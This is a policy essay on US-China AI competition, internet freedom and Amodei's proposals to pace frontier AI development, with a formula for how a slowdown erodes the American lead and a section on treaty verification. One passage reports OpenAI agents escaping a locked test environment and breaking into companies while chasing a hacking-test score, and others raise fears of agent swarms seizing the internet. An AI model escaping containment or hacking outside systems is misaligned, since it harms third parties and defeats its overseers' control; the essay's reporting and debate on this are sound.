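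They apply the same standard to the federal government. They consider the operative provisions of Trump's order on "woke AI" largely reasonable, but object to any pressure on developers to match a government's views. They also criticise European law for requiring the largest platforms and AI companies to reduce vaguely defined harms to society. They argue that democracies that regulate speech this way will have nothing better to offer countries considering China's model.

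This is a better argument about internet freedom than the five-step one because it doesn't depend on who wins a race. A law that makes American chatbots avoid politics affects everyone who uses them, including people in Brazil and Kenya. American courts could strike down such a law, so the danger is smaller than in China, where no judge would strike down the rules on "socialist core values". But even then, a company that changed its chatbot to comply may not change it back.

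The objection applies to some AI laws but hardly to others. The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois concern catastrophes such as biological attacks, and don't restrict which political opinions a model may express. Instructions for making a pathogen are also a kind of speech, so the distinction isn't perfectly clean, but a rule about pathogens is very different from a rule about elections. Someone mainly concerned with a free internet has more reason to oppose a badly written deepfake law than a test for hacking ability.

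### The part language models played

China pursued most of these campaigns without a lead in language models, and often before such models mattered. Huawei proposed New IP three years before ChatGPT came out. The facial recognition drafts and the deals that Beraja and colleagues studied date from the same period. Customers were buying Geedge's main product, which inspects network traffic, while Chinese language models were still poor. When Zuckerberg warned in 2019 that Chinese values might come to define the internet, he was talking about social networks.

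Language models matter more to the World AI Cooperation Organization, because free models are part of what China can offer its members. Xinhua boasted at the time of the Shanghai conference that people had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times. The best Chinese models were still months behind the American ones, but China had the good, cheap and available models it needed.

Advances in language models may well make the internet more authoritarian in countries that want to use them for censorship. Older censorship systems search for forbidden words, which people evade with puns and code words, whereas a language model can recognise a complaint about corruption however the writer phrases it. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for teaching a language model to do this. Censors could review far more text with such a tool than with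 human staff.

Censors can pick out complaints with a free model that is a year or two old, so they don't need the best model, or a Chinese one. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that appeared to come from China and had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests in Western countries. The tool seemed to run on Meta's Llama.

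## The 2026 proposal to slow down by no more than the lead

Opponents of AI regulation say that if American companies slow down, China will jump ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called that argument "absolutely correct" in an interview with ChinaTalk shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. But he also wanted time to make AI safe, and he suggested using export controls on chips to create a lead that would allow it. If the United States were two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to work on safety and still be in front.

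Amodei was more afraid of an even contest. If the two countries were level, he said, both would have strong economic and military reasons to press on. The United States would have to worry that Chinese models were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate the United States. A law could make American companies slow down together, but no authority could make both countries do so. He thought only very convincing evidence of danger would bring them to an agreement, and he didn't think anybody had it yet.

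The two-year lead in Amodei's example was hypothetical. By Epoch AI's count, the real lead has not exceeded 14 months since 2023, and the evidence now points to about three to eight months. Amodei's example used up a quarter of the lead, which would be about six weeks if the lead were six months.

### A petition from inside the companies

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test of hacking ability. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training.

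By the end of that month, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. Amodei signed it, along with several companies' chief scientists and co-founders. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* counted more than 1,200 signatures and reported that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

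The signatories said no company could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios compared this to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slowed down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. The same reasoning applies to countries, so an American law alone would not solve the problem.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected the first criticisms. Some critics called the signatories naive about China, and others suspected the leading companies of wanting rules to protect them from competitors. Critics also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop on its own. In November, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for anybody else, which made that question harder to answer.

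### Three steps and a limit

Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September (Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

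He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

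Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government help, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit output. Amodei thought the steps could happen in a different order, and that some would be much harder than others.

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, China could pull ahead, which Amodei and Treasury Secretary Bessent both consider a grave danger.

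This proposal is the most serious attempt to regulate frontier AI while accepting the argument about China. It acknowledges that a slowdown has drawbacks and limits it to the length of the lead, which can be measured. But Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is two to four times a six-month lead, so gaining that much time would require a longer lead or a slowdown in China too.

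Slowing down by the full lead would also leave the two countries level, the situation Amodei described to ChinaTalk as a dilemma with no options. A government that took both of his warnings seriously would have to slow down by much less than the lead.

### What a slowdown does to the lead

How much of the lead a slowdown uses up depends on how far Chinese companies rely on copying. Call the lead L, in months. Let d be the number of months of progress that American companies give up, and s the share of Chinese progress that depends on copying them. If nothing else changes, the lead afterwards is:

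L − (1 − s) × d

Suppose the lead is six months and American companies stop work completely for six months. If copying makes no difference (s = 0), Chinese companies advance by six months and the lead disappears. If half of their progress depends on copying (s = 0.5), they advance by only three months, and America keeps a three-month lead. The results are the same if American companies instead work at half speed for a year.

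The formula also gives the longest slowdown America could afford before the lead ran out, which is L ÷ (1 − s):

| Lead at the start | No Chinese progress depends on copying | A quarter does | Half does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | about 11 months | 16 months |

Nobody knows the value of s. The evidence of distillation suggests that it is above zero, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own inventions suggest that it is well below one. *America First*, a newsletter post written after the July statement, says that if Chinese progress depends heavily enough on American progress, the United States could slow AI progress worldwide by slowing its own, without a treaty. The post calls this speculation and proposes that researchers measure how much of each foreign release comes from the public abilities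 of American models.

A good objection to counting on s at all is that if American companies stopped tomorrow, Chinese companies could keep copying the models that were already public until they caught up with them. In the extreme case, they would keep their full speed until then and drop to half speed afterwards. A six-month slowdown would then use up a six-month lead, just as if s were zero. With the same lead and a 12-month slowdown, Chinese companies would draw level halfway through and finish three months ahead, whereas the table shows them level at the end.

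So for any slowdown within Amodei's limit, the Chinese habit of copying might not protect the American lead at all. The effect is probably less extreme, because there is less to learn from a model only slightly better than one's own, so copying should help less as the gap narrows. American companies can also make distillation harder. But a government that planned a slowdown assuming s was 0.5 could find out too late that it had used up the lead.

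American companies could avoid some of this by delaying releases while continuing their research. *America First* points out that this would delay public use of new models, and copying by competitors, without necessarily slowing internal progress. The lead would probably grow. However, delaying releases would not address Amodei's main fear, which is of AI that improves AI inside the companies.

### Five principles for a law

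On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into the outline of a law for companies at or near the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five principles, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised them:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess a frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outsiders test the models, with the power to block a release or an internal training run.
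3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies wait before they use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

In September Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies spend on capabilities research. According to Parekh (2026), in the second part of *AI*, he now prefers thresholds based on capability because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh describes the testing rule and the thresholds together as close to a licence to train. Together, they go further than SB 1047, which would have restricted the use and release of a dangerous model but still let its maker train it.

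How much the speed limit slows research depends on how useful AI is for AI research. Suppose a company trains a better model every 90 days, and each one speeds up research by 10% compared with the one before. A 90-day wait means that researchers always work with the previous model, so they go about 9% more slowly than they could. At that rate a six-month lead would last more than five years. But if each model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would halve the researchers' speed, and the lead would be gone in a year if Chinese companies kept up the pace American companies would have had without the rule. The rule slows research only a little while AI contributes little, and a great deal once recursive self-improvement takes off. Amodei intends this, but that would also be the worst time for a country to be the only one with such a rule.

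Anthropic has started to follow a weaker version of the proposal. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable, though safety and security researchers may use it. It has moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January at the earliest, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial".

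Under the formula, a six-week delay would reduce a six-month lead to four and a half months if copying made no difference and every American company waited. If only Anthropic waits, OpenAI or Google can take its place at the frontier, and the country's lead need not change. The delay is therefore a much bigger risk for Anthropic's shareholders than for the United States. OpenAI published its own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people but proposing no waiting period or government enforcement.

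Amodei's November essay deals with China briefly. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his argument that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills on chips. Mowshowitz agrees with him about this, though he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low. Yet Amodei also wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Precautions that add a few months of delay would fit within that lead, but the year or two he asked for in September would not, unless China slowed down as well.

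### Washington's answer

Altman, Elon Musk, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft all responded favourably to the September essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. President Trump replied to the essay on Truth Social, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Parekh writes that Washington then called the idea a hoax.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House, with the heads of the technology companies present. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding" (webindia123, 2026, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead,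 project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

Amodei was more positive, and wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Such evaluators would be useful, because nobody can enforce a speed limit without knowing what the companies are doing. But if they find a broken promise, somebody has to act on it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this point about Amodei's comparison with banking. A bank obeys its supervisors because the government can punish it, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring a moral obligation. Karpf adds that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation.

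The administration has taken some small steps with China. Before talks that Bessent was to lead in September, the Center for American Progress urged both countries to share their concerns about losing control of AI and to begin discussing how to moderate its speed. Around the time of a Chinese state visit that month, the White House announced an incident hotline and encouraged further cooperation, and Amodei welcomed both. American officials could use a hotline to warn Beijing that a swarm of agents had escaped, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But the hotline doesn't limit what either country builds, so it falls well short of the coordination in Amodei's third step.

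His second step may have a better chance. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. The bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Too weak on China, or too frightened of it

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage". Leavy sees two ways to win, producing the open-weight model that everyone builds on and reaching superintelligence first, and thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. The argument about open weights is stronger. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, so capability thresholds would probably keep America's most powerful models closed. But the models developers download most are much smaller, and a threshold set at the frontier would not restrict them.

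On superintelligence, Leavy's objection depends on how much the United States would lose by slowing down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) thinks the country can slow down without falling behind because its real advantage is in compute rather than in a few months of research. Parrack puts that advantage at about nine to one. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American company could therefore work at little more than half speed and still keep up. Even with equal models, America could run about nine times as many copies of them, in the economy or in its armed forces.

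If American research is 1.9 times as fast, the lead should have grown by more than five months a year, but the measurements don't show that. Copying could explain the difference. If it does, it accounts for nearly half of Chinese progress, close to the 0.5 in the example above. This is a very rough inference from one estimate, but it shows that Parrack's argument works only if American companies can keep their methods to themselves. Parrack accepts this, calling the lead illusory if China can take most of it overnight by distillation or theft, and wants companies to use the time to improve their security.

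Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow development at all, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. That may be true of some accidents. But if haste reliably wasted time, companies would have a selfish reason to slow down and would hardly need a law.

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, criticises Amodei from the other direction. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". Different countries may lead in benchmarks, hacking, robotics, manufacturing and adoption. Amodei fears that China would dominate democracies with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that a country whose AI scores higher on tests would still have to find the minerals, build the factories and supply the units.

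Amodei's limit is hard to apply because the lead, L, is not a single number. In late 2026 it was about three months on a general index and six or seven months for hacking, and in several kinds of manufacturing China is ahead. A government would have to decide which lead to use as the limit. Since Amodei is mainly worried about cyberattacks and loss of control, the lead in hacking seems more sensible than the general one, and it would allow a slowdown about twice as long.

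Bauschard finds two further weaknesses. First, Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but he assumes when he discusses China that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. Second, a large American lead could make Beijing think it has little time left to act. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. If so, the lead that is supposed to allow time for safety would itself be dangerous. A small lead could be dangerous too, because Washington could panic for the same reason.

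In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that governments are wrong to believe they can gain security by giving up safety rules, because rivals soon match any lead that deregulation produces. As evidence, Abiri cites how quickly Chinese models narrowed the gap in Stanford's chatbot ratings up to early 2025. The risks last, Abiri argues, because weaker rules make it easier for hostile states and terrorists to misuse AI and harder for anyone to control it.

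Abiri's argument is strong against people who would drop a useful safety rule to gain a few weeks. It is weaker against Amodei, who thinks the next few years may be decisive and that even a temporary lead could matter. Abiri also says that good rules often help innovation, as environmental standards helped electric car makers. That point doesn't apply to a rule meant to slow capabilities, because such a rule fails if it doesn't slow them.

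### The view from China

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the state-run Global Times gathered several researchers to respond. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He said Amodei admits that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open models.

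These comments appeared in a government newspaper, but the difficulty Xiang describes is real. America can carry out the slowdown without falling behind only if its lead is long, and the measures that lengthen the lead give China less reason to trust the people proposing a joint slowdown. A reader's letter in Singapore's Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), made a similar complaint about tone, calling it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after describing it as "authoritarian" and a "grave danger".

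Noahpinion, an economics blog, argues for the opposite order, saying that China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. But a country that is catching up has little reason to accept a freeze that would make its inferior position permanent. China might prefer an agreement that let it catch up first, which the United States would never sign.

Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond the government. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his programming skills within a year, but he keeps working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. He had no petition to sign, but his reasoning is almost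 the same as that of the Americans who signed the July statement.

### Checking that both sides slow down

Most people who want to stop AI development altogether want both the US and China to stop. Pause AI, a campaign group quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, asks for an international treaty with enough enforcement that China would want to sign it. Enforcement would depend on each country being able to check whether the other was complying.

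If the treaty limited compute, inspectors would have to find the chips and learn what they were being used for. Large sites are easy to find, as Epoch AI's satellite study of Huawei's campus showed, but a company could cheat with a much smaller one. About 7,600 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a year while drawing only about 10 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply. Anthropic has reported that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less compute than such a run.

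Inspectors would therefore need records of where chips went after they left the factory. Amodei supports the Chip Security Act, among other bills. The version senators introduced in 2025 would have required exported American chips to report their location. Huawei's chips would need a similar system, and the Chinese government would have to let foreigners check it. Inspectors would also have to tell research apart from serving customers, since the same chips do both. A company that said it was answering customers' questions could be generating data to train its next model.

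A treaty based on capability, which is closer to what Amodei now wants, would rely less on accountants and more on testers, who would have to examine unreleased models and check that the company had no better one elsewhere. Embedded evaluators could do this at Anthropic. But the American government would be as reluctant to admit Chinese evaluators there as China would be to let METR into DeepSeek, because anyone who understands a training run well enough to judge it could pass on how it works. The two countries might accept evaluators from a third country, or software that reports on a run without revealing its details, but each government would have to be convinced that the other could not tamper with the software.

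New algorithms are the hardest part to check. A researcher can think of one during a slowdown and save it for later, and no satellite or meter would detect it. A treaty could limit the experiments needed to test the idea, but it couldn't stop researchers from coming up with it.

Verification has to catch cheating before the cheater catches up, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose both countries agree to work at half speed while the United States is six months ahead, and China secretly returns to full speed. China would gain half a month every month and draw level after a year, so inspectors would have most of that year to catch it. If the lead were three months, China would draw level in six months, and if there were no lead, it would be ahead at once.
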